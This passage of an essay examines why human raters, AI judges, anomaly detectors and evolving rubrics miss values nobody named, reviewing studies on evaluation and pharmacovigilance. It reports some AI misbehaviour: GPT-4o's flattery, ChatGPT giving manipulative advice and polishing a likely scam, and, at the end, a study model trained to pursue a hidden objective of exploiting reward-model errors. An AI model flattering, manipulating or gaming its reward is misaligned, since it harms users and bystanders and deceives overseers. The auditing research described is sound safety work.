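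The comparison with a critical chatbot makes the results harder to interpret. According to the preprint, the researchers told this chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have rated it lower because it was harsh, and some of the apologies may have been a response to being scolded. The researchers did not include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

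The missing apologies may also not all have been losses. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had already decided that the writer was in the wrong. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts in the live chats, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

### Which failures come to light

Cases like these can show that a company's tests lacked a dimension and that the company later added it, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. They cannot show how many dimensions are still missing, because they include only failures that someone has found. OpenAI searches its conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that it has not listed in advance, but these searches can only add to the known cases.

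The known cases are probably not typical, either. Users complained about GPT-4o because its flattery irritated them, and a researcher asked about goblins after happening to see some. A failure that pleases the user and harms someone outside the conversation is much less likely to surface. For example, if Claude tells a user that her partner is manipulative, she may click thumbs-up, and her partner will never see the response.

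Suppose a chatbot has 40 faults that annoy users and 40 that please them, and its developer discovers 20 of the annoying faults but only two of the pleasing ones. Someone who read about all 22 would conclude that about nine in ten faults annoy users, when only half do. Adding more complaint buttons would make this estimate even less accurate, because users would mostly report the faults that annoy them.

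Deliberate searches such as the one by Sharma and colleagues do not rely on complaints, but they find only what somebody has defined. The researchers chose the three kinds of distortion themselves. They also chose factors that might make the distortions worse, such as emotional attachment to Claude, partly because these had stood out in a first look at the data. AI companies also decide what to study and publish, and Anthropic acknowledges that the analyses they release often address the company's questions and not those of outside researchers. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three external institutions design their own studies of Claude conversations, since people outside the company may think of questions that nobody inside it would ask.

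Developers could roughly estimate how many faults remain unrecognised by recording how long each known fault existed before anyone recognised it. They would usually have to search old data for the fault after it has been named. OpenAI suspects, for instance, that the goblins started before GPT-5.1. If a company's models acquire two new faults a month and each goes unrecognised for six months on average, about 12 unrecognised faults exist at any time. The true number would be higher, because the average leaves out faults that nobody ever finds.

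## Whether AI judges and other detectors share the limit

Testers can read only a small share of a chatbot's conversations. An AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person, could read all of them, including those with faults too rare for any tester to encounter. But reading more conversations does not help if the judge does not detect the fault, just as adding raters does not help if they all overlook the same thing.

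### Errors that users notice and AI judges pass over

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared what users complain about with what an AI judge picks up. They began with 500 difficult questions, many of them about software or mathematics, and with answers from OpenAI's model o3. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote four flawed versions of each answer:

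- One version reversed a cause and its effect. For example, it might blame high inflation on the central bank's decision to raise interest rates, when inflation had forced that decision.
- One left out an essential detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to deleting inactive users.
- One replaced a name, number or software library with a plausible wrong one.
- One reversed a piece of logic, so that an installation should go ahead only if the user is not an administrator.

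Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short complaint about each error, like one a user might type on a phone. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revised each flawed answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. The researchers did the same with 1,000 replies from real conversations in which the user had objected to something.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the complaint and decided whether a revision had dealt with it. Separately, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint and picked the better one.

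The complaints helped Gemini 3 Flash, which fixed 96% of the planted errors with the complaint and 86% without it. For the real complaints, the figures were 89% and 70%. But when the judge compared the two revisions, it more often picked the one written without the complaint. This could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the problem, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked separately at the pairs in which only the revision written with the complaint had fixed it.

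| Problem and model that revised the answer | Pairs | Judge picked the fixed answer | Judge picked the unfixed answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 55% | 39% | 6% |
| Planted error, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| Real complaint, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| Real complaint, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54% | 41% | 6% |

The judge could recognise the planted errors. When it compared a flawed answer with the original, and the error was almost the only difference, it picked the original 97% to 99% of the time. But two revisions of the same answer differ in many other ways. In revisions made without the complaint, a larger share of the changes were to tone, length and layout, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favours such changes over a correction.

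The judge had instructions to consider accuracy but still missed errors of fact and logic, so naming the dimension was not enough. Its failures are more like those of the people who missed critical errors when checking machine-written summaries than that of the man who watched the dice and did not think of gambling.

### Whether a judge misses what it could not have fixed

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model judges badly where it also revises badly. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one had fixed the planted error. Gemini 3 Flash picked the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the same error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the complaint to fix it.

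One explanation is that the model lacks something it needs for both tasks. Another is that some errors are harder for everyone, in which case any judge would do worse on the second group. Testing a judge of similar ability from another developer could help separate these explanations. If its accuracy also fell by 15 points, the errors were probably harder for everyone.

When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, it picked the right one 68% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on the errors that Gemini 3 Flash could not fix unaided, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Gemini 3 Flash, at about 55% each. A company may therefore gain little by using a slightly stronger version of its chatbot as the judge.

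The results for real complaints are less reliable. Human annotators checked a sample of the judge's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured agreement between the annotators and the judge with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, so some revisions counted as fixes in the lower half of the table may not have fixed the problem.

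The figures are also a reason for caution. Across all the real complaints, the judge picked Gemini 3 Flash's revision with the complaint 32.5% of the time. The rate was 34.0% in the pairs where only that revision was labelled "fixed". Either the fix had almost no effect on the judge's choices, or the label carried little information. Nobody checked these choices by hand, because annotators found the long answers too hard to compare.

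The study also provides little evidence about values, because the planted errors were factual and logical. In the real conversations, the researchers used a model to remove complaints that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, and this removed slightly more than half of them. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. That complaint may well express a value, which the user had not mentioned in the request. An experiment closer to the question here would plant a stranger's diagnosis in an otherwise helpful answer and test whether the judge still picked that answer.

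People who feel uneasy about an answer but cannot say why may still help a model correct it. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues replaced the full complaint with a bare "Wrong" or "Nope" on a sample of the planted errors, the share of errors fixed still rose, from 86% to 90% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 49% to 60% for Qwen3-8B. However, Gemini 3 Flash became slightly worse at fixing reversed causes, and every complaint in the experiment was justified, while real users' complaints are not always justified. Even so, developers may lose useful information if they discard ratings that come without a reason.

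### When the criteria are known but their weights are not

An AI judge can also go wrong when it has every relevant criterion. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. One reply names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric rewards all four features but does not assign them weights. If the first reply's two features are weighted 0.35 each and the second reply's 0.15 each, the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the second reply wins by the same margin.

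Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for picking a winner in such a case without declaring the extra assumption that decides it. To measure how often this happens, they told six models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The models had to pick a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, the models had to reply that the winner was undetermined.

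All six models handled every clear case correctly, but in the 1,345 cases of conflict they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels of the two answers to see which choices stayed the same. In all 577 that did, the model had picked the answer that was better on more criteria, even though the instructions forbade majority voting.

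Models that reason step by step before answering made only two such violations in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot supply a weight that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, compared actual answers under a rubric with no stated weights, it did not state the assumption that decided its choice in about 30% of 400 conflicts.

Weighing criteria badly is a different problem from missing one, but it can undo the benefit of adding the missing criterion. Suppose a clinic discovers that its rubric omits privacy and adds a line for it. One reply is more accurate and clearer than another but reveals a neighbour's diagnosis. A judge that counts criteria would prefer that reply by two to one. The clinic also has to specify that no gain in clarity makes up for revealing private information.

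### Detectors that need no list of faults

Rubrics and complaints both require somebody to describe what is wrong. An anomaly detector instead learns what is normal and flags whatever departs from it. This seems to avoid the problem entirely, because the detector could flag a reply that violates privacy for looking unusual, even if nobody had thought of privacy in advance.

A common detector design estimates how densely normal examples surround each point and flags the points where they are sparse. But density depends on how someone chooses to describe the examples. Suppose a clinic records how long each member of staff waits between opening one patient's file and the next, and 10% of the gaps last one to two minutes, 50% two to ten, and 40% ten to twenty.

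| Gap between files | The same gap as files per hour | Share of gaps | Density per minute | Density per file per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 minutes | 30–60 | 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 2–10 minutes | 6–30 | 50% | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| 10–20 minutes | 3–6 | 40% | 4% | 13.3% |

If the clinic measures minutes per file, the slowest readers are in the sparsest region, because their 40% is spread over ten minutes while the fastest readers' 10% falls within one. If it measures files per hour, the fastest readers are in the sparsest region, because they are spread over a range of 30 files per hour and the slowest over a range of three. A detector that flags the sparsest region would flag slow readers under one measure and fast readers under the other, though both measures describe the same events and either can be calculated from the other.

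The general rule is the change-of-variables formula. If z = f(x) is a new description of x, then

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

so the density falls wherever the new description stretches the scale and rises wherever it compresses it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Under mild conditions, there is a reversible description that gives every point any density one likes. With two or more dimensions, it is even possible to swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while the overall distribution stays exactly the same.

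One of their examples uses an image that is nearly all black except for a few white pixels. Most people would call the white pixels anomalies. But "black" in this image covers a range of colours a thousand times as large as "white" does, so a particular shade of black is as rare as white. A detector with a perfect model of the distribution treats the two alike and flags a certain dark grey instead. People see the white pixels as odd because they group all the blacks together, and the densities don't contain that grouping.

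The theorem shows that the choice of description contains knowledge about which differences matter. It does not show that such detectors usually fail, because a designer would not choose a description in order to defeat the detector. Le Lan and Dinh recommend making that knowledge explicit, for instance by dividing the density of normal examples by the density one would expect among anomalies, which cancels out the effect of the description. If the clinic guesses that 80% of an intruder's gaps would last one to two minutes and 1% would last ten to twenty, the ratios are 10/80 and 40/1 whether it counts minutes or files per hour. But the clinic then has to guess what an intruder would do, and an intruder who reads slowly would look more normal than most of the staff.

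### Why no detector works against everything

A better score does not remove this dependence. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, under a weak condition, any test that scores one example at a time and raises an alarm for certain scores does no better than guessing against some abnormal sources. This holds even if the test uses perfect knowledge of what is normal.

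The proof constructs a source whose examples differ from normal ones but have the same distribution of scores. At the clinic, this could be a clerk who opens files at the usual pace but chooses her neighbours' files. A detector that scores only pace and flags 5% of ordinary activity will also flag 5% of hers. This is the same argument as the one about fixed criteria, with a score in place of a rubric.

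The two papers disagree about the cause of a well-known failure, in which models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles give higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models, since a perfect model of animals and vehicles should give house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that a little random noise in the images would make every picture possible, so even a perfect model could fail. On either account, someone has to specify which departures from normal the detector should catch.

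Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when a detector trained only on normal examples can learn to detect the many kinds of anomaly it may encounter later. In ordinary classification, theorems can guarantee that a learner approaches the best available rule whatever the data look like. Fang and colleagues show that no such general guarantee is possible for this task. One reason is that normal and abnormal examples may overlap, but the task can be impossible even when they do not.

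Their results also include cases in which detection can be learned. For a standard type of neural network, if normal and abnormal examples never overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. It is also learnable for images that differ clearly from the normal ones in both subject and style. By analogy, a detector might learn to catch a clinic's reply that breaks into insults, because it looks unlike anything else the clinic sends. It might still miss a reply that gives the right dosage to the wrong person, because that reply differs from a good one only in a name.

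### How three working systems meet the problem

Computer security has two main ways of detecting intruders. One compares network traffic with signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. Its alarms are easy to interpret, but it misses attacks that nobody has described. The other learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies so rarely used anomaly detection despite extensive research on it. They pointed out that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something new. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, and an alarm shows only that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack.

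False alarms make this worse. Suppose ten of a network's million daily connections are attacks, and the detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand normal connections. The operator gets about 1,009 alarms a day, fewer than 1% of them for attacks. An evaluator who investigated every unusual chatbot reply could likewise spend most of their time on harmless ones, such as limericks or answers in Welsh. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to define narrowly what they want to detect, which makes the detector more useful but much less likely to find what nobody had thought of.

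The immune system is a tempting model for something better, because it copes with germs that no ancestor ever met. As *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008) explains, the body destroys immature T-cells, a type of white blood cell, if they bind to its own molecules. Stephanie Forrest and colleagues turned this into a method for computers called negative selection:

1. Collect examples of normal behaviour, the "self".
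2. Generate candidate detectors, often at random, and delete any that match the self.
3. Compare new activity with the surviving detectors, and raise an alarm if one of them matches.

Each detector has to match many strings of data, or the system would need an impossible number of detectors. This generality leaves some abnormal strings that no permissible detector can match. D'haeseleer calls these strings holes in *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection Theory* and proves that they exist for a large class of matching rules.

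An invented example shows how a hole arises. A clinic logs everything it sends in three fields: what it sent, how, and to whom. A detector matches a record if they agree in at least two neighbouring fields. The log of normal behaviour contains two records:

- diagnosis, by letter, to the patient
- invoice, by letter, to the employer

Suppose the clinic now sends a diagnosis by letter to the employer. To match this record, a detector must contain either "diagnosis, by letter" or "by letter, to the employer". The clinic has already deleted every such detector, because the first pair also appears in the normal diagnosis and the second in the normal invoice. The problem is the combination of "diagnosis" and "to the employer", and the system never checks those two fields together.

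Adding more detectors cannot fill this hole. In *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection*, D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman found much faster ways to generate detectors, but speed helps only with strings that some detector could match. Installing the system at several clinics would not help either if they had the same normal records and matching rule, even though each would generate its own random detectors. Changing the order of the fields does work in this case. If "what" and "to whom" are neighbours, a detector for "diagnosis, to the employer" matches neither normal record and survives. Other combinations may then become holes, so a designer can run several sets of detectors with different field orders.

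Biological T-cells also need a second signal, besides a match, before they act. According to *AIS for Misbehavior Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2009), this signal comes from the innate immune system, an older set of defences that responds to tissue damage as well as to harmful invaders. This is why foreign material such as food usually doesn't provoke an attack. For an evaluator, the nearest equivalent of tissue damage is a complaint from someone the output has hurt.

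Drug regulators rely heavily on that kind of signal. Late in 1961, the doctors Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia linked the sedative thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected side effects, and later opened it to patients. People who report do not have to prove that the drug caused the effect, and they can describe whatever worries them in their own words.

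Analysts then look for drugs that appear unusually often with a particular reaction. A simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the reaction's share of all reports about one drug by its share of reports about all other drugs combined. In 2001, Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Sarah Davis proposed investigating a drug and reaction when the ratio was at least two, there were at least three cases, and a statistical test indicated that chance was an unlikely explanation.

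Few people would have listed compulsive gambling in advance as a side effect of a drug, but some drugs for Parkinson's disease can cause it, and doctors began publishing cases around 2000. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of 1,000 reports about such a drug mention gambling, compared with 100 of 500,000 reports about other drugs. Gambling then appears in 1.2% of the reports about this drug and 0.02% of the reports about the others, a ratio of 60.

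If the database instead files gambling under "abnormal behaviour", the signal can disappear. That heading might cover 40 of the 1,000 reports about the drug (4%) and 15,000 of the 500,000 others (3%), a ratio of 1.3. An analyst who looks only at the headings would see nothing worth investigating, but could still find the signal by reading the original descriptions.

Side effects can also go unreported. A patient who has lost his savings may not think to tell his neurologist, and a neurologist who hears about it may not think of the tablets. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed studies of under-reporting and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Side effects that are also common illnesses are especially hard to spot. Few doctors would suspect a painkiller when an elderly patient has a heart attack, and Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004 after a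 controlled trial, rather than reports, had shown the increased risk. Thalidomide's harm was discovered sooner than it might have been because the defects were so rare and visible.

| Detector | What it represents | What escapes it | How it gains a new dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures of attacks | Patterns from known attacks | Attacks that nobody has described | An analyst studies an attack and writes a signature |
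| Anomaly detection in networks | Chosen measurements of normal traffic | Attacks that look normal on those measurements | An engineer adds a measurement |
| Negative selection | Normal records and a matching rule | Holes | A designer changes the encoding or the rule |
| Reports of side effects | Suspicions, filed under set terms | Harms that nobody connects with the drug, or that broad terms hide | Somebody describes a new harm and the database adds a term |
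| AI judge | The text, its instructions and what it learned in training | Errors that polish outweighs, and perhaps considerations it does not apply | Somebody changes the instructions or the training, or a model suggests a criterion |
| Human rater | What the rater notices and thinks of | Violations of values not in mind | An example, a complaint, a new concept or a change of heart |

### What is different about people

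Every detector in the table depends on how it represents the world, so the limit applies to software as well as to human raters. The theorems rule out a detector with no gaps. Replacing raters with software does change which violations are missed, and that difference can be useful, because two detectors with different gaps catch more together than either does alone.

People do seem unusual in being able to notice a violation before they have a category for it. The manager would not sign the condolence letter, and OpenAI's testers felt that the sycophantic model was slightly off. The manager's reluctance already included a judgment that something was wrong. An anomaly score also comes without an explanation, but it measures only how rare something is, so an exceptionally kind letter could get the same score as a cruel one.

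It is not known whether AI judges have anything like this unease. They read the whole text and are not limited to a rubric's criteria, so a violation that nobody named could lower their overall score. In the comparisons by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, however, the judge was swayed mostly by polish, apart from the error itself. Researchers could test for such unease by giving judges pairs of replies that score equally on every written criterion, which would also settle the question for people if done with human evaluators.

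People also revise their criteria without anyone reprogramming them. Five of the nine participants in the EvalGen study wanted new criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, whereas an engineer has to update a network detector. Language models fall somewhere in between. They can write new criteria on request, but when Szymanski and colleagues gave five models from 2024 some answers to read, the models, unlike people, did not add criteria for what was wrong or missing. Newer models may well do better. People's freedom to revise also has a drawback, since they can relax a criterion to suit what the system produces.

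People share blind spots because they grow up with the same customs and words. Copies of a program also share blind spots, but a programmer can inspect the program's matching rule and work out what it misses. Nobody can do that for a culture, and its members are poorly placed to try. AI judges learn from people's writing and often from their ratings, so they probably inherit some of these blind spots.

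AI judges are trained on far more text than any one rater reads, including complaints from people who were ignored. A judge trained on farmworkers' accounts of harassment has the concept available, even if it does not apply it to the case in hand. Its omissions may therefore more often resemble forgetting a value than never having formed it, which would make them easier to correct with a reminder.

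Anomaly detectors have the most trouble with a violation that nearly everyone commits, because they learn it as part of what is normal. A detector trained on the pictures other parents were posting would not have flagged the father's photographs of his daughter.

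## What trials of methods for finding missing criteria have shown

The friend who told the father that his daughter might mind the photographs offered him a missing criterion, though he took years to accept it. Researchers have tried to find such criteria more systematically by asking people to think again, searching users' reactions and ratings for clues, and having language models write new criteria during training.

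### Asking people to think again

Students who list their objectives for a decision leave out about half of those they later recognise. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for the causes and tested several remedies.

Researchers asked 94 students to list what mattered to them in choosing a poster, then showed them 36 possible objectives and asked why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% said they had thought too narrowly and 36% said they had not thought hard enough. Another 6% said they could not put objectives into words, as we would expect if some of their values were unnamed.

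Bond and colleagues also looked for narrow thinking in their 2008 data. They sorted the objectives from the first study into four categories, then ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had listed in each. Students had listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. This is weak evidence of narrow thinking, because ranking the categories guarantees a gap between them. If 14 objectives are spread evenly over four categories and a student remembers six at random, the student will list on average about 2.5 from the best category and 0.6 from the worst.

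The first experiment tested category headings. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added 4.5 more under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". They later ticked an average of 21.9 objectives on a master list. Their first lists had covered 9.6 of these and their additions another 2.9, so they had still missed 9.4. Every student got both the headings and a second chance, so either could have helped them add objectives.

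In the second experiment, with 158 MBA students, some students had the headings from the start. They listed 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for those without headings, but both groups missed an average of 7.9 of the objectives they later ticked. The headings led students to write more specific objectives without covering more of what mattered to them. A third group saw four sample objectives and missed 10.8 on average. The samples may have kept other objectives out of mind, as a partial fault tree did for people explaining why a car would not start.

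In the third experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can add more without much extra effort.

| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
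|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning made the largest difference, and adding the headings did not significantly increase it. Students rated the added objectives about as important as their original ones (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9), so they were not just padding their lists. But the table counts the objectives students wrote down, and the second experiment had shown that people can list more objectives and still miss as many. Even after the most successful requests, students recognised many objectives on the master list that they had not written down.

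A developer could easily add a similar warning to the end of an evaluation form. It should help people remember values they have forgotten, although nobody in these experiments was judging an output. Headings might help some people put an unnamed value into words. Neither would have helped the father, because he didn't yet hold the value he would have needed to list.

### Looking for clues in users' reactions

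People who cannot say what is wrong with a reply may still show that something is wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched past ChatGPT conversations for such signs, using data from people whose settings allowed it. AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then assessed, without a list of faults to look for, whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain it. They then grouped the problems by theme.

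Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT's macro deleted entire rows. The user cared about the rest of the data but had not thought to say so, so this is close to a forgotten value. In another, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of help instead of taking the obvious next step. A rater who saw only one of these messages would have had little reason to object.

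The method seems best suited to values that users have not yet named, because a user can become irritated without knowing why and the judge can suggest a reason. However, the judge's explanation may be wrong, just as raters sometimes blame the wrong feature. A judge that sees an upset user may also be more likely to find fault, which could explain some of the doubling in the rate.

A search can focus on conversations with twice the usual rate of violations and still leave out most violations. Suppose mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 4% of these contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. Searching only the conversations where mood worsens would cover 400 violations and leave out 1,800.

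It would also tend to leave out the same kinds of violation each time. When a reply pleases the user, as GPT-4o's flattery often did, their mood is unlikely to worsen. Harm to other people can go unnoticed for the same reason. When one user asked for help making a girl cry, ChatGPT gave him increasingly manipulative advice. The judges found this conversation because he became anxious about whether she would reply. If the tactics had worked, he might have been delighted. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judges also flagged a conversation in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which looked like a possible scam. They took the distressed pleas in the message as a sign of the user's own mood.

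OpenAI also tested the judges on a set of real conversations and examples from people who had tried to provoke bad behaviour. Newer models did better on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged problems that are real) with recall (the share of real problems that are flagged). Human experts labelled how serious the problems were, and presumably also decided which problems counted as real.

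A test that treats the experts' labels as the correct answers can't measure recall for problems the experts missed. Suppose a set of conversations contains 100 problems and the experts recognise 80. A judge that finds 60 of those 80 and five of the other 20 has a true recall of 65%, but its measured recall is 75%. The five problems that only the judge found count as false alarms, which lowers its measured precision even though the problems are real.

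### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric that works well at the start of training may work badly once the model has learned to satisfy it in ways nobody foresaw. Several research teams have therefore had a language model add criteria as training proceeds.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* uses a model to compare two replies to the same prompt, one from the model in training and the other from an earlier version of it. The comparing model lists differences that the rubric does not cover, turns them into criteria and gives each a weight. After eight comparisons, it merges duplicates and adds about eight criteria to the ones people wrote.

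On AlpacaEval, a standard test in which an AI judge compares replies, the trained model won 55.0% of comparisons, up from 46.4% when it trained on the human-written criteria alone. Some of this gain probably came from longer replies, because after a correction for length the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. Deriving criteria by comparing replies seemed to matter, since criteria based on single replies raised the uncorrected win rate only to 48.1%.

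Some of the new criteria addressed ways of gaming the rubric, such as listing far more items than the question needs. Others prohibited switching languages halfway through a reply. These were not a complete surprise, because someone had already noticed the problem and instructed the comparing model to watch for it.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used changing rubrics to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. Their rubric writer receives several reports and the search results behind them. It can then add criteria that reward newly discovered information or penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. Adding these criteria raised average test scores by up to two points over using the initial criteria alone.

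In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write video scripts. The model writes eight scripts for each request. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, another model may replace that criterion with one that addresses remaining differences between the scripts. In one example, all eight scripts included everything requested, so the new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script got zero because it described its ghost as a fear of failure and never explained the supernatural events.

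Tian and colleagues found that criteria penalising flaws raised scores by 3.82 points out of 100 over fixed rubrics, while criteria rewarding good qualities raised them by 1.98. The same model, GPT-5.4, wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, so the scores may be biased towards qualities in its own criteria. But human readers also preferred scripts from the changing rubrics. When five computer science PhD students compared 60 pairs, the majority chose the script from the changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the one from fixed rubrics in 13.

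| Method | Source of new criteria | What happens to old criteria | Gain over fixed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Differences between two replies | They stay | 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, or 2.4 after correcting for length |
| DR Tulu | Differences between reports, and search results | The initial ones stay, but later ones may go | Up to 2 points on average over three tests |
| RARE | Differences between eight scripts | New ones may replace those that every script satisfies | 3.8 points on average over three types of video |

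These methods cannot easily find a fault that every reply shares. The instructions in the first method forbid criteria that are not based on one of the two replies. If both replies reveal a patient's diagnosis, comparing them gives the model, like a human rater, no reason to think of privacy. If only one does, the model still has to notice the difference and consider it important.

Adding the right criterion would not help much in that case either. All three methods reinforce replies that score above the average for the same prompt. If every reply leaks, a privacy criterion lowers all their scores equally, so training has no better reply to reinforce. Someone would first have to supply a reply that does not leak.

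Criteria for rare violations may also rank below criteria for more common differences. Shao and colleagues rank the later criteria by how much their scores vary and keep only the top ones. If one reply in eight leaks private information, a pass-or-fail privacy criterion has a standard deviation of 0.33. A criterion that half the replies fail has a standard deviation of 0.50 and would rank higher, even if it concerned only headings. If training stopped the leaks, every reply would pass the privacy criterion and the method would drop it. Leaks could then return without a penalty until the model detected them again. Tian and colleagues checked for this kind of relapse and found that their model still largely satisfied the earlier requirements.

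A web search can reveal some missing criteria even when the replies being compared don't differ on them. For example, a search for medical guidance might turn up a rule about confidentiality that every reply ignored. Shao and colleagues found that initial rubrics written after a web search had slightly higher average test scores than those written without one (56.7 versus 55.6).

Scores from a changing rubric are also hard to compare over time, as they are when people change their criteria. In the version of RARE that looked for flaws, unchanged scripts that had received full marks on the old criteria averaged 0.82 out of 1 on the criteria that replaced them. Shao and colleagues also found that higher rewards during training did not necessarily mean better test results.

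All three teams measured progress with fixed tests, which makes the comparison fair, but such tests contain only criteria that somebody already had. If a new rubric had taught a model to protect bystanders' privacy, a test without that criterion would have shown no gain. The trials provide good evidence that changing rubrics can improve replies, but much less evidence that these methods find values people have missed. The methods may well recover forgotten values and identify some differences that raters only sense. Nobody asked the people concerned whether they accepted the new criteria, so the trials give no evidence about unformed values.

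### Finding out what ratings reward

Ratings can reflect considerations that nobody wrote down. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to extract them from 160,800 pairs of conversations that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They chose 19 features, had a version of GPT-4 record which of them each text contained, and estimated how each feature affected a reward model's score.

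Before training on these comparisons, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text with otherwise similar features, and after training it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. The model also learned to penalise breaches of privacy, but Revel and colleagues could measure this only because privacy was on their list.

In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model still scored the reply that people had rejected above the one they had chosen. Where the reward model disagreed with people both before and after training, GPT-4 agreed with people only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model had agreed with them throughout. Revel and colleagues partly blame noise in the human ratings. People may also have noticed something that neither model took into account.

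In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict which reply people choose, without having to choose those features in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, neural networks that represent each text by a small number of active features from a much larger set. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports a similar analysis of six datasets, in which just five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal. One of these concepts is whether the reply has several paragraphs with headings.

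This could help with values people have not yet named. If the manager who would not sign the condolence letter compared hundreds of drafts, the analysis might show that she consistently rejects the ones that dwell on the dead man's work. She could then say whether that was what bothered her.

Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that people express in it. If the two replies in every pair reveal the same things about third parties, the ratings cannot show whether raters care about privacy. Suppose instead that the replies differ in this way in 400 pairs, and raters choose the more revealing one in 200 of them. The dataset could have measured a preference for privacy, but the raters expressed none. They may not mind the disclosures, or they may not have thought about them, and a developer could ask them which. Developers could therefore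 use the analysis to suggest forgotten values for people to consider, though this use is untested.

Features that predict ratings are not necessarily values. If many ratings express no genuine preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, a pattern in them may reflect only habit or the wording of the question. When people do have a preference, others may misread it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a rater who preferred a reply for its considerate questions and open tone, and warns that someone who saw only the choice might infer an entirely wrong principle. Asking raters for their reasons helps only with considerations they can put into words.

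### Searching for a planted fault

None of the methods described so far was tested against a complete list of what it should have found. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault and asking people to look for it, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that its training had not rewarded. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

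Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. They searched the training data, tested the model's behaviour and examined its internal features with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find the objective.

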